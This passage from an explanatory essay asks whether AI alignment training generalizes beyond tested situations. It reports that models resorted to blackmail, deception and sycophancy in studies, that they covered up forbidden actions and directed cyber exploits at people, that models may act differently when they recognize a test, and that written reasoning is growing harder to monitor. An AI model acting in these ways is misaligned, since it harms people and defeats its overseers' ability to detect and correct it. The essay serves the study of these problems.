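Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit for a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots improved the honeypot results but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, where the model that had learned from advice did best. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on artificial honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to benefit from the newer methods. Training a model on the situations used to test it can therefore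 make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

In other experiments, the researchers took a model that had only been through pre-training, then trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, followed by ordinary conversations. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail and many described everyday difficult conversations. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards.

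These results are good evidence that training on reasons and principles can generalize further than training on examples of correct behaviour, but weaker evidence about situations that nobody foresaw. To create the advice examples, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them and asked which principles were relevant. Although the dilemmas were new to the model, its developers had anticipated them, so this was not a test of what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

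### Fixes for known failures

Training against a test can also improve behaviour that the test does not cover. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on another model, aiming to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making that model less capable. It worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark that the researchers had held back, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

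The variety of tests may have helped, much as varying the coin's position did. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three benchmarks for privacy violations alone. But people had already identified all ten failures and worked out how to measure them. The study shows that a fix can carry over to new tests of a known failure, which is easier than preventing a failure that nobody has thought of.

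Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, was less optimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, because some methods can carry over well even if training often does not. Lindsey offers this judgment in support of his team's research plans and gives no failure rate. It still deserves weight because the team investigates real incidents, including cyber exploits that AI systems directed at real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

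A model whose safety training generalizes poorly may still behave well most of the time. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), a co-author of *Teaching Claude Why*, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

### Looking inside the model

Lindsey wants researchers to monitor models' internal activity, partly because their written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

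Recognizing a harmful aim from a model's internal activity would be close to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed. Researchers who could do this might catch such an aim in a situation that nobody had planned for or tested. But they would need to know that the signs they had learned to recognize meant the same thing there.

Developers also cannot safely test some situations that they do foresee. Carlsmith calls situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". For example, a developer cannot responsibly give a model control of a real power grid to see what it does. A simulation is safer, but a model that recognizes it as a simulation may behave differently. Developers therefore have to rely on good behaviour in safe situations carrying over to dangerous ones.

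### Skill and aims

Companies can prepare a system for safety tests, just as they can for large sets of test tasks. If a model behaves well in ten thousand prepared dilemmas, its good behaviour may still be limited to situations its developers foresaw, as an office program's abilities are.

The comparison fails when a system remains skilled in situations where it no longer behaves well. The office program prints an error message and stops when it receives an unfamiliar request, whereas the CoinRun agent carried on skilfully towards the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, which can only cause accidents, because a capable agent can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

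Experience may also correct a lack of skill more easily than a wrong goal. If the warehouse robot's bridge collapses, its parcels get wet and it can learn to build a better bridge. If it blocks a fire exit with pallets, the parcels still arrive on time, and the robot may get no sign that anything is wrong. It could keep getting better at solving unforeseen problems without learning which solutions people would accept.

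Neither definition of general intelligence requires a system to have particular goals, so a system could meet both and still pursue the wrong ones. Tests in unfamiliar situations should therefore score separately whether the system can handle the situation and whether it does what people wanted. In a game where an agent is supposed to collect a coin, for example, a single score would not distinguish an agent that couldn't reach the coin from one that could but ran past it.
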